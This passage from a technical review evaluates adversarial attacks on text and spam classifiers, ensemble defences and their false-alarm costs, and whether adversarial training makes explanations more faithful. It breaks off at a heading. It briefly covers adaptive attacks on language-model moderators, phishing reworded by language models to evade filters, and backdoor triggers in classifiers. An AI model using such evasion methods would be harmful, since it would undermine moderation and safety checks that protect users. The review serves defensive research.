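Salman and colleagues favour the mixed ensemble, but its figures are doubtful. Their text gives its result for look-alikes as 91.42% in one place and 88.6%, the figure in their table, in another. The table's figures for this ensemble are also inconsistent. Adding up the results of the three rules counts each message once for every spam vote it receives, so the total should equal the sum of the members' separate results. Both totals are about 147 for the original three members, but for the mixed ensemble the rules add up to 157.8 and the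 members to 185.5.

If the 88.6% is roughly right, the ensemble caught about nine percentage points more of the look-alike spam than its adversarially trained member alone. On the other edits that survive delivery, it gained at most 1.2 points. BERT trained on all the edits caught 99.5% of look-alikes by itself. The ensemble therefore offers some protection against a trick the defender did not foresee, but once the trick is known, training on it works better.

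### False alarms when spam is rare

Adversarial training on all edits raised BERT's false-alarm rate from 0.30% to 0.82% of legitimate messages, so it blocked nearly three times as many of them. The new rate was still small compared with the ensembles' rates.

Under the flag-if-any rule, an ensemble's false-alarm rate depends largely on the member that raises the most false alarms. The LSTM alone wrongly flagged 2.90% of legitimate messages, which accounts for nearly all the false alarms of the three-member ensemble. The jump to 13.80% among the public models comes from one member with a rate of 13.02%. The rates reported for five and seven of the researchers' own classifiers cannot be right if the members are the ones described. An ensemble under this rule cannot raise more false alarms than all its members combined, and the seven members' rates add up to 6.4%, well below the reported 11.36%.

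How serious a false-alarm rate is depends on how much of the traffic is spam. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are spam:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\times\pi}{\text{TPR}\times\pi + \text{FPR}\times(1-\pi)}$$

Here π is the share of messages that are spam, TPR the share of spam that the filter catches, and FPR the share of legitimate messages that it flags. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are spam. The BERT classifier trained on all edits catches 98.66% of them, or about 493. It also flags 0.82% of the 9,500 legitimate messages, or about 78. About 493 of the 571 flagged messages are therefore spam, a precision of 86.36%, and roughly one in seven is legitimate. On a test set that is half spam, the same classifier has a precision of 99.18%.

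Salman and colleagues made this calculation only for adversarially trained BERT. The same formula gives the following results for other filters, all on unaltered messages:

| Filter | Spam caught, of 500 | Legitimate messages flagged, of 9,500 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 495 | 29 | 94.6% |
| BERT, trained on all edits | 493 | 78 | 86.4% |
| Mixed ensemble, flag-if-any | 497 | 279 | 64.0% |
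| Mezo | 460 | 389 | 54.2% |
| Seven public models, flag-if-any | 491 | 1,321 | 27.1% |

A 5% share of spam is a harsh assumption. Salman and colleagues cite 13.4% for an older collection of messages and 35% for recent SMS traffic worldwide. At 13.4%, BERT trained on all edits would have a precision of about 95%. The share of harmful messages can be low in other uses, though, and operators may not know their filter's false-alarm rate. *SITO* (2026), a commissioned audit of a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, notes that the vendor's documentation, written for a different version, gives no figure for this rate.

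#### The recommended settings

For one-time passwords and bank alerts, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account, Salman and colleagues recommend majority vote or flag-only-if-all. If an operator must use flag-if-any, they suggest at most three members. They give no measurements for their claim that the two stricter rules often bring false alarms close to zero. The members' individual false-alarm rates support the claim for their own three-member ensemble. Any two members include BERT or fastText, whose rates are 0.30% and 0.34%, so a majority vote can wrongly flag at most 0.64% of messages.

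But that majority vote caught only 45.4% of the look-alike spam, hardly more than ordinary BERT alone. BERT trained on all edits caught 99.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.82%. It looks like the better choice for a bank that can anticipate the edits.

For traffic with a lot of marketing, the paper recommends ensembles of five or seven classifiers that flag a message if any member flags it. Its figures make this hard to justify. Going from three to seven of the paper's own classifiers reduces missed spam from 0.40% to 0.21% but raises false alarms from 2.86% to 11.36%. Even if half of 10,000 messages were spam, the larger ensemble would catch about ten more spam messages and block 425 more legitimate ones. It would also catch only 1.6 percentage points more of the look-alike spam.

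### Only the spam was altered

Like GREATER's attack success rates, the scores in the attack test cover only one class of text, so a filter can score well by flagging too much. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025), an earlier study, tested language models with much the same messages and edits. Without any special training, LLaMA-2, an older open model with 70 billion parameters, caught between 94.9% and 98.5% of the altered spam, but it also flagged 52.6% of legitimate messages. Mixtral, another open model, did much better after training on ordinary labelled messages, catching 97.4% to 100% of the altered spam and flagging 0.96% of legitimate messages. On these figures, a single larger model could beat the mixed ensemble on both measures, though it would need far more computation per message.

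Legitimate messages can also contain typing errors, letters from other alphabets or invisible characters copied from a web page. BERT trained on all edits caught 97.9% of unaltered spam but 99.7% of spam with an inserted letter. The training data contained deliberately altered spam but no deliberately altered legitimate messages, so BERT may have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of spam. Attributions might have revealed this, but Salman and colleagues did not measure explanations for any of their classifiers.

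Shill and Nandi tested detectors of machine-written text by altering both human and machine-written texts. In 39 of 162 combinations of detector and attack, altering only the machine-written texts seemed to make them easier to distinguish from human texts. When they altered the human texts in the same way, no significant improvement remained. One detector, set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, flagged 98% of human texts with invisible characters. Their detectors mostly measure how predictable a text is, so a spam filter might react less strongly. Salman and colleagues' false-alarm rates still do not cover legitimate messages with unusual characters.

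### Stronger attacks, and other filters in use

Salman and colleagues say they found their visible edits by searching for versions that fool a classifier, but they do not say which classifier they used. They evidently did not run the search against each filter in turn, because one public model caught 78.3% of the unaltered spam and 89.0% of the messages with inserted letters, and a search against that model would not have chosen edits that made spam easier for it to catch. The results therefore apply to fixed edits, not to an adaptive attack on the ensemble. Adaptive attacks do work against language models used for content moderation. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 80.3% against leading models after twelve rounds of revision.

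The spam study did not test paraphrases either, but other studies suggest that paraphrasing can weaken email filters. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) reports that Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint all became less accurate on phishing emails after a language model had rephrased them. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten phishing detectors, including the released version of SpamAssassin, on the same 1,600 phishing messages rewritten in different ways. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, SpamAssassin scored 0.23 when the rewriting mainly swapped synonyms and 0.42 when a language model rewrote the messages more freely. ScamLLM, an academic detector, scored 0.57 on the synonym swaps and 0.01 on the freer rewriting. The two detectors might complement each other in an ensemble, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

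Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025), in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o to accounts with three large providers. Outlook let 96% through and Gmail 86%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. Yahoo also flagged 58% to 66% of legitimate emails written by a language model, while Outlook flagged none. The results show the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms in widely used filters. The sample is small, and the test does not measure robustness to rewording because the emails were newly written rather than altered versions of emails the filters had caught.

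## Measurements of explanations after adversarial training

Adversarial training changes which features of a text a classifier responds to, so it may also change explanations of the classifier's decisions. Researchers disagree about whether the explanations improve, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure them. This is because the usual test of an explanation is to delete words, and a robust classifier may react differently to deletion whether or not the explanation is accurate.

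### Reasons to expect better or worse explanations

If replacing "superb" with "terrific" changes a classifier's label, the classifier depends on a difference that readers consider irrelevant. A classifier that treats the two words alike should give them similar attributions, so its explanations should be more stable and look more sensible.

Ordinary adversarial training does not ensure this, because it rewards the right label whatever the reason for it. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, describe a classifier that correctly labels both versions of a positive film review. It relies on "clever" in the original but on the neutral word "cinema" in the altered version. This reliance on "cinema" also makes it mislabel an altered negative review. Their method, FLAT, learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for each vocabulary word and multiplies the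 word's vector by it. Training penalises any difference between the scores of a word and its substitute. Chen and Ji report that FLAT made both predictions and explanations more robust for four kinds of classifier.

A score that is the same in every sentence cannot reflect context, though. In *XAI-Attack*, Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) give the example of "enjoy", which usually signals a positive review but not in "Hard to say who might enjoy this". Their attack uses methods such as LIME to find words that led to wrong predictions, then inserts those words into other texts. They expect that a classifier trained on these texts may either shift weight from "enjoy" to the words around it or discard a useful word and learn new biases. Even the better outcome could make explanations harder to read, since a list of word scores is least informative when the decision depends on combinations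 of many words.

Some of the optimism comes from images, where adversarial training often leads networks to use features that people can recognise. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, warns that this need not hold for other data, where adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. In support, the paper cites an attack on reading-comprehension systems, an attack on speech recognition and a paper on convolutional networks in engineering. None of these appears to measure explanations of text classifiers, so the warning is reasonable but remains an inference for them.

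Results from other kinds of data are mixed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained models of student course data. After adversarial training, the explanations consistently marked fewer features as important, the opposite of reliance spreading across more features. The results also varied significantly less in two courses.

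### A2T and the deletion score

The most direct measurement on text comes from Yoo and Qi, who explained their A2T-trained classifiers with LIME. They scored the explanations by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which measures how far the classifier's confidence falls as a program deletes the words that the explanation ranks highest. For one text it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(x_{(0)}) - f(x_{(k)})\right]$$

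Here f is the classifier's probability for the target label, x₍₀₎ is the full text, and x₍ₖ₎ is the text without its k highest-ranked words. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.80 after removing one word and 0.50 after removing two. The drops from 0.95 are 0.15 and 0.45, which add up to 0.60, so the score is 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20. The divisor is 3 because the formula also counts the full text, whose drop is zero.

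Yoo and Qi deleted up to ten words from each of 1,000 test texts per dataset, and LIME used 1,000 altered copies of each text. The table gives average scores, apparently multiplied by 100. Back-translation, a general way to produce extra training data, translates texts into German and back.

| Training | BERT, IMDB | BERT, short film reviews | BERT, Yelp | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, short film reviews | RoBERTa, Yelp |
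|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| A2T-MLM | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −1.13 |
| SSMBA | 7.21 | 32.21 | 10.94 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| Back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −1.06 |

A2T raised BERT's score by about three points on IMDB and by less than one point on the other two datasets. RoBERTa's score stayed near zero throughout. Yoo and Qi conclude that A2T improves interpretability and suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT.

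Only the gain on IMDB is sizeable, and the table does not show how much scores vary between training runs, so there is nothing to compare the gain with. Scores are also not comparable across datasets, because ten words are about half of a short review but only about a twentieth of an IMDB review. The score does not follow robustness closely. On IMDB, SSMBA training protected BERT against the context-aware attack slightly better than A2T training did, but the AOPC score of the SSMBA-trained model fell.

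Some of the scores may reflect a fault in the measurement. A score of 0.01 on short reviews means that deleting up to ten of the most important words, often half the review, left RoBERTa's confidence unchanged on average. RoBERTa labels 87.5% of these reviews correctly, so it must be using some of their words. LIME may have failed to identify them, or the calculation may contain an error. BERT with back-translation scored 0.39 on the short reviews, which is just as odd because ordinary BERT was equally accurate on them and scored 33.43.

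### Why a higher score can mislead

A classifier that relies evenly on several words can get a low AOPC score even if the explanation is perfect. In the earlier example, three words add 3, 0.5 and 0.5 to a raw score, which gives a probability of 0.98. An even split of 1.33 each gives the same probability. Deleting one and then two words lowers it to 0.73 and 0.62 in the uneven case, for an AOPC of 0.20, but only to 0.94 and 0.79 in the even case, for an AOPC of 0.08. If adversarial training spreads reliance over more words, as the theory predicts for simple classifiers, it should therefore lower AOPC without making the explanations less accurate.

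A classifier's confidence also affects AOPC. Suppose deleting a word changes the difference between the raw scores from 2.0 to −0.5. The probability then falls from 0.88 to 0.38, a drop of 0.50. Doubling all the raw scores changes no labels, but the probability then falls from 0.98 to 0.27, a drop of 0.71. Adversarial training can change how confident a classifier is, so part of a change in AOPC may be unrelated to the explanations.

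Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, examined what happens when programs remove words one at a time. In their example, a phrase from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", the three most important words were "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". The program either replaced each removed word with a marker for an unknown word or deleted it.

| Words removed | Positive probability, marker | Positive probability, deletion |
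|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| "beautiful" | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Also "images" | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Also "solemn" | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| Also "The" | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| Also "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The classifier still labelled the text positive when only "words" remained. From these figures, AOPC would be 0.08 with markers and 0.04 with deletion, although the classifier and the ranking are the same. The rise in confidence at the end has no sensible interpretation. Crothers and colleagues found that removing words moves a text's internal representation away from those of the original dataset, so the classifier has to classify texts unlike any it was trained on. An adversarially trained classifier has been trained on more unusual texts than an ordinary one, and may respond differently to removed words for that reason alone.

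Crothers and colleagues also compared BERT and RoBERTa using a related score, which rises when fewer removals are needed to flip the label. On a dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, though the two classified about equally well. RoBERTa kept its original label throughout the removals for 86% of the comments, and BERT for 9%. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment should rarely make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score arguably reflects sensible behaviour. On tweets about climate change, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT, 72.2 to 67.8. Crothers and colleagues conclude that deletion scores can compare explanation methods on one model, but should not be used to rank models by interpretability. The same caution applies to A2T's results, which compare different models, because training changes the weights.

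Yoo and Qi do not report a baseline in which random words are deleted. If deleting ten random words lowered the A2T classifier's confidence more than the ordinary classifier's, the rise in AOPC could come from a general sensitivity to missing words.

### REGEX, measured against random words

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) included such a baseline. Its method, REGEX, combines robustness training with guidance from explanations. The robustness part applies adversarial training to word vectors and penalises large gradients. The guidance part scores words with integrated gradients, masks the lowest-scoring ones, and trains the model's attention (the weights it uses to mix word vectors) to match the scores.

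They used two deletion measures. Comprehensiveness is how much confidence drops without the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is how much confidence remains with only those words. They averaged each measure over extracts of 1% to 50% of the text and scaled it by the drop caused by a blank text, which should reduce the effect of differences in confidence. Higher scores are better for both. The table shows the change from ordinary training to REGEX on IMDB and on Amazon reviews of musical instruments. DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input, and scaled attention multiplies attention weights by gradients.

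| Ranking of words | IMDB, comprehensiveness | IMDB, sufficiency | Amazon, comprehensiveness | Amazon, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.36 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.58 |
| DeepLift | 0.25 → 0.62 | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.82 |
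| Scaled attention | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.82 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.34 → 0.82 |

On IMDB, the scores for random words hardly moved while the others rose, so the explanations probably became more faithful. On Amazon, the sufficiency of integrated gradients more than tripled, but so did that of random words, and the method's lead over random words grew only from 0.01 to 0.06. Its comprehensiveness fell by 0.10, as did that of random words. These scores changed mostly because the classifier's tolerance of missing words changed. DeepLift improved by much more than this would explain, with its lead in sufficiency growing from 0.05 to 0.30.

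Removing each part of REGEX in turn shows that robustness training accounted for most of the gain in comprehensiveness. On one-sentence film reviews, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.25 after ordinary training and 0.52 with the full method. It fell to 0.44 without explanation guidance and to 0.17, below the ordinary model, without robustness training. Scaled attention showed the same pattern, scoring 0.39 after ordinary training, 0.56 with the full method, 0.54 without explanation guidance and 0.33 without robustness training. This is the clearest evidence that robustness training itself can raise deletion scores on text. However, the main experiments include no attack programs, so they don't establish how much more robust the classifiers became.

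Li and colleagues ran two other checks that avoid some of the problems with deletion. In one, they trained a new classifier only on the extracted words, so that shortened texts were normal for it. The benefit of using the REGEX model again depended on the explanation method. With DeepLift's top 10% of words from Yelp reviews, the new classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 93.6 to 97.1 when the words came from the REGEX model. With integrated gradients, it fell slightly, from 71.9 to 71.2.

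The other check compared models trained from four random starting points. If two models behave almost identically, large differences between their explanations are hard to justify, although the models may really have learned different reasons. The overlap between the top quarter of words, measured as the number shared divided by the number in either selection, averaged 0.36 for ordinary models and 0.49 with REGEX. Two random selections would give about 0.14. Explanations were more consistent with REGEX, but those from two REGEX models still differed on many of the words. Training with REGEX took 2.1 times as long, but classification took no longer.

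### Training on explanations instead of attacks

Few measurements on text date from 2025 or 2026. The closest, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), tests the reverse effect, whether better explanations make a classifier more robust. It trains RoBERTa so that the model's integrated gradients match target word scores. The targets combine LIME scores computed on a larger language model, integrated gradients from an earlier RoBERTa, and scores from a new method called CAP. CAP shows the larger model the full list of labels, which should help it find the words that distinguish similar labels, such as the words "set" and "check" in requests about alarms.

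On bank customers' requests with 77 labels, this training, which used no attacks, raised accuracy on altered texts from 70.3% to 85.0% and clean accuracy from 92.6% to 93.5%. Both explanation scores also improved. Comprehensiveness rose from 56.7 to 68.2, and sufficiency, defined here as a loss of confidence (lower is better), fell from 35.9 to 24.0.

However, the altered texts favoured the new method, because GPT-4o produced them by adding or replacing keywords that CAP had identified. Replacing "set" with "check" in a request about an alarm would also change the true label, so a classifier could be marked wrong for labelling the new request correctly. The results include no random baseline. When the researchers used only five training examples per label, accuracy on altered texts and comprehensiveness did not always improve together. On one dataset of everyday requests, targets from CAP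 alone raised accuracy on altered texts from 71.7% to 73.4% but left comprehensiveness almost unchanged, at 65.4 and 65.7.

### Rationales that agree with people's

A developer can also train a model to extract the rationales that people would choose. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) did this with AT-BMC, a BERT model that produces a label and a rationale together. Both outputs use the same encoder, the layers that turn words into vectors. The part that extracts the rationale also receives the predicted label.

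During training, a program changed names, places and numbers outside the human-marked rationale, and a procedure based on FreeLB perturbed the word vectors. A separate component, the boundary match constraint, trained the model to pair the first word of each rationale with its last.

The researchers used about 50,000 film reviews, 1,800 of which had marked rationales, and MultiRC, in which the model reads a passage and judges whether a proposed answer to a question about it is correct. They scored the model's rationales by token F1, which is high only if the model extracts most of the words people marked and few others.

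| Version | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, token F1 | MultiRC, accuracy | MultiRC, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.0% | 50.6 | 67.7% | 57.3 |
| Without altered texts | 93.5% | 48.0 | 66.6% | 55.5 |
| Without vector perturbation | 93.6% | 48.1 | 63.6% | 55.5 |
| Without either | 93.1% | 47.7 | 63.9% | 54.7 |
| Without boundary matching | 93.8% | 47.4 | 67.2% | 55.7 |
| Without the predicted label | 93.7% | 49.8 | 65.3% | 56.2 |

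Adversarial training as a whole added about three points of token F1 on each dataset. On film reviews, removing both kinds of alteration lowered token F1 only slightly more than removing one, so their benefits mostly overlap. Boundary matching, which does not involve attacks, helped about as much on these reviews. Replacing BERT with a large RoBERTa raised token F1 by another nine points.

AT-BMC's reported robustness is doubtful. On 100 film reviews, the success rate of PWWS fell from 96.7% against ordinary BERT to 26.9% against AT-BMC, and TextFooler's fell from 98.9% to 57.7%. AT-BMC's accuracy was 38% under PWWS and 22% under TextFooler. Since the success rate is the share of correctly labelled reviews that an attack flips, AT-BMC must have labelled only 52 of the 100 reviews correctly before either attack, despite its 94% accuracy on the full test set. A classifier that gave nearly every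 review the same label would also score about 50% and be very hard to fool. Unless the sample was extremely unusual, something was wrong with the classifier or the set-up in this test.

Even without that problem, token F1 measures agreement with people, which is a form of plausibility. Two annotators judged 50 of AT-BMC's rationales from correctly classified examples in each dataset and found 45 and 47 relevant to the label, compared with 39 and 42 without boundary matching. These are good results for readers who want to check a label quickly. But AT-BMC's classifier reads the whole text, so a rationale can support the right label without being the classifier's reason for it. Li and colleagues conclude that robust models lead to better rationales, but their experiments leave open whether those rationales are more faithful.

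### When an explanation ought to change

Many tests give stable explanations better scores. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) searches for word swaps that change a model's explanation but not its label, and tests models including an adversarially trained BERT. In one example, "it's a charming and often affecting journey" became "it's a beautifull and often afflicted rook". The label stayed positive, but confidence fell from 100% to 72%. The altered sentence no longer makes sense, so the basis for the classifier's prediction had probably changed, and a faithful explanation should have changed too.

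*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that stabilise saliency maps (which highlight the influential parts of an input) under attack. A stable explanation does not guarantee that the model uses the right features. For example, a method that always highlighted the first three words would give perfectly stable but useless explanations.

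Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, turn the stability test around. If a small alteration flips the classifier's label, its reasons must have changed, so a faithful explanation should differ between the two texts. They call the size of this difference adversarial sensitivity and define it as

$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

where τ is the correlation between the two rankings of words. Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and a distance of 0. Reversed rankings have a distance of 1, and unrelated ones average about 0.5.

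They tested six explanation methods on ordinary BERT and DistilBERT classifiers and kept only altered texts for which the classifier was at least 70% confident in its new label. The table gives results for BERT, with comprehensiveness for comparison. "Times input" means the method multiplies the gradients by the word vectors.

| Explanation | SST2, comprehensiveness | SST2, words replaced | SST2, names or numbers changed | News, words replaced |
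|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Shapley values | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

LIME and Shapley values did well on both comprehensiveness and sensitivity. The plain gradient had middling comprehensiveness but hardly changed when the label flipped. Gradient times input had low comprehensiveness and high sensitivity. A developer could therefore choose a different method depending on the test.

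Manna and Sett describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, and it is easy to pass. An explanation that assigned random scores would get about 0.5, roughly the same as integrated gradients. High scores can also arise almost automatically when there are only two labels. In the invented film review, "superb" counts towards "positive" and "thin" counts against it. If an attack flips the label to "negative", "thin" counts for the decision and the substitute for "superb" counts against it. The ranking reverses even if each word pushes the classifier in the same direction as before. This may be why changing only a name or number gave distances of up to 0.86, but that attack flipped fewer than 1% of the SST2 texts, so those distances may be based on very few examples. The reversal could also explain why most methods scored lower on news, which has four labels.

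Comparing sensitivity before and after adversarial training needs care because the test uses only successful attacks. The attacks that succeed after training may involve different texts, so a change in the average distance could come from those texts rather than from better or worse explanations. A fairer test would use the same pairs of texts for both classifiers and separate the pairs where the label flips from those where it holds. When the label holds, the explanation should stay the same only if the basis for the prediction did, which the researchers would have to check by testing the classifier itself.

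## Explaining an ensemble, and using explanations to detect attacks

The members of an ensemble can predict the same label while relying on different words, so an explanation of the ensemble has to combine its members' explanations. Whether this can be done exactly depends on how the ensemble combines their predictions.

### When members' scores average exactly

Suppose an ensemble averages its members' probabilities with fixed weights aₘ. Let fₘ(S) be member m's probability for a label when it sees only the words in S. The Shapley value φᵢ of word i then averages in the same way:

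$$f(S)=\sum_m a_m f_m(S)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(f)=\sum_m a_m\,\phi_i(f_m)$$

A Shapley value is an average of differences between outputs, so a program can average over the members before or after taking those differences and get the same result. The same is true of integrated gradients if the program first adds up each member's scores for each word, and of LIME if all members get the same reduced texts and the fit keeps every word.

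The rule fails if the weights depend on the text, as ARHOCD's do, because removing a word then changes the weights as well as the members' outputs. It also fails if the members treat missing words differently. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, warn that Shapley values are "far from unique" even for one model, because they depend on theoretical and practical choices. For text, one such choice is whether to mask a missing word or delete it.

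An exact average can still hide disagreement between members. Suppose two members classify the invented film review, and only the words "thin" and "superb" affect their predictions. Member A treats "thin" as criticism, but member B treats it as praise, perhaps because it learned the word from laptop reviews. The table gives each member's probability of a positive label.

| Words visible | Member A | Member B | Average |
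|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "thin" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "superb" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

"Thin" has a Shapley value of −0.25 for A and +0.25 for B, so its value for the ensemble is zero. This is correct, since masking "thin" doesn't change the average probability. "Superb" has values of 0.45 and 0.15, which average to 0.30. A moderator who saw only the averaged values would conclude that "thin" played no part, but both members rely on it and one gives it the wrong sign. If the reviewer had written "weak" instead of "thin", both members might have treated it as criticism, and the ensemble's probability could have been well below 0.80.

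The averaging rule fails under majority vote. Suppose that two members vote "positive" whenever a text contains "superb", and a third does so whenever it contains "acting". The first two always outvote the third, so "superb" alone decides the result and should score 1, while "acting" should score 0. Averaging the members' scores gives ⅔ and ⅓ instead. These averages do exactly explain the share of members voting "positive", so an operator can use them for that purpose, as long as readers know that they don't explain the winning label.

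### Four ways to explain the whole

An operator has four main options for explaining an ensemble. The last column gives the number of classifier runs needed to explain one decision, assuming the ensemble has five members and the explainer, such as LIME, uses 1,000 altered copies of the text.

| Option | What it explains | What it loses | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attributions | The averaged probability or the vote share | Disagreement between members | 5,000 |
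| Each member's attribution, with its weight | The same, member by member | Simplicity, since readers get five lists | 5,000 |
| Black-box explainer on the whole ensemble | The final output under any rule | Which member was responsible | 5,000 |
| One model trained to imitate the ensemble | The imitation | Whatever the imitation gets wrong | 1,000, after training |

The first three options require the same computation because every query to the ensemble runs all five members. An operator who saves each member's outputs can produce all three explanations from the same 5,000 runs, so there is little reason to compute only the average. Showing the average with the range across members would reveal cases like "thin" without giving readers five full lists.

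Of the three explainers, only the black-box one works for a system like ARHOCD, but using it there takes a lot of computation. With nine rewordings per text, 1,000 altered copies require 50,000 classifier runs and 9,000 rewordings by a language model. The language model might also put back a word that the explainer had deleted, which would make the word look unimportant. For a majority vote, the explainer should use the vote share rather than the winning label, because deleting a few words seldom changes the label and so leaves LIME little variation to fit.

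Gradient attributions take far fewer runs, but they are not always reliable. *ICE* (2026) compared attributions with random choices of words for seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama. In 18 of 56 English deletion tests, the attributions did worse than chance. Most of these failures involved gradient attributions, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Averaging five unfaithful attributions would not make them faithful, so an operator has to check each member's attributions separately.

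Imitation gives the simplest explanations, but they describe the imitation rather than the ensemble. The imitation could match the ensemble's label on nearly every ordinary text and still rely on different words. Unless it was trained on altered texts, it is also most likely to differ from the ensemble on those texts, where an explanation matters most. An operator could replace the ensemble with the imitation so that the explanations describe the system in use, but would then have to test the imitation's robustness from scratch.

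Attributions will probably often differ between members of an ensemble. In the REGEX experiments, many of the top words differed even between models that had only different random starting points. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes "model consistency", a test that treats stable scores across similar models as a sign of faithfulness. That test does not suit ensembles well, because an ensemble works best when its members rely on different things.

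### The nearest measurement of faithfulness

A brief search found no study that measured the faithfulness of explanations for an ensemble of adversarially trained text classifiers. The closest is Wang and Jia's work on EnsembleSHAP, where the votes come from one BERT model applied to many masked copies of a text.

Wang and Jia also tested explanations of IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered. Deleting the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest changed the vote's label for 98% of these reviews, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values and 28% for LIME, both computed on the underlying model. Altered texts are often close to the point where the label changes, which probably raised all three figures. Wang and Jia did not run Shapley values or LIME on the whole vote because of the computation required, so it is unclear how much of EnsembleSHAP's lead comes from a better method and how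 much from explaining the vote itself.

EnsembleSHAP was also tested on a backdoored model, which an attacker has trained to give a certain label whenever trigger words appear. On IMDB, EnsembleSHAP's five highest-ranked words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. A moderator could use such a list to find the inserted triggers.

### GPS: masking important words

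Several defences use attributions to detect tampering automatically. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from the idea that an altered text lies close to the boundary between two labels, where small changes have large effects. Their program works as follows:

1. It runs the classifier on the text and averages the final vectors of the tokens into one vector for the whole text, called its embedding.
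2. It ranks the words by the length of their gradients, using the loss for the predicted label because the true label is unknown.
3. It masks the 20 highest-ranked words one at a time and measures how far the embedding moves each time. The measure is one minus the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.
4. A small neural network takes each word's importance and the movement it caused, in the order of the text, and decides whether someone has altered the text.

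On average, masking a word moved the embedding by 0.014 for unaltered texts and 0.028 for altered ones. The table gives the share of texts that each detector classified correctly, averaged over three datasets and two classifiers. The sharpness detector measures how steeply the loss rises around a text. TextShield is an earlier detector that Tuck and Verma rebuilt from its published description.

| Attack | GPS | GPS, random words | Sharpness | TextShield |
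|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83% | 71% | 85% | 81% |
| TextFooler | 89% | 78% | 87% | 86% |
| DeepWordBug | 93% | 83% | 85% | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of over 85% holds on average, but GPS scored below 85% in five of the six tests against BERT-Attack, a context-aware attack. Its lowest score was 75.5%.

Choosing words at random produced nearly the same gap in movement between altered and unaltered texts as choosing them by gradient, with ratios of 1.88 and 1.93 respectively. Altered texts are evidently less stable in general, which can be seen without using an explanation. Choosing words by gradient still raised detection accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the gradient values themselves, which the neural network also receives.

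GPS did not always work against an attack it had not been trained on. When trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings and tested on BERT-Attack, it had an F1 score of 0.649. A detector that flagged every text would score 0.667 if half the test texts were altered, as in training. Training on BERT-Attack and testing on DeepWordBug gave a much higher score, 0.862. GPS also needs access to the classifier's internals, so a customer of an online moderation service could not use it.

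### Alert-ME: detect, repair and call for help

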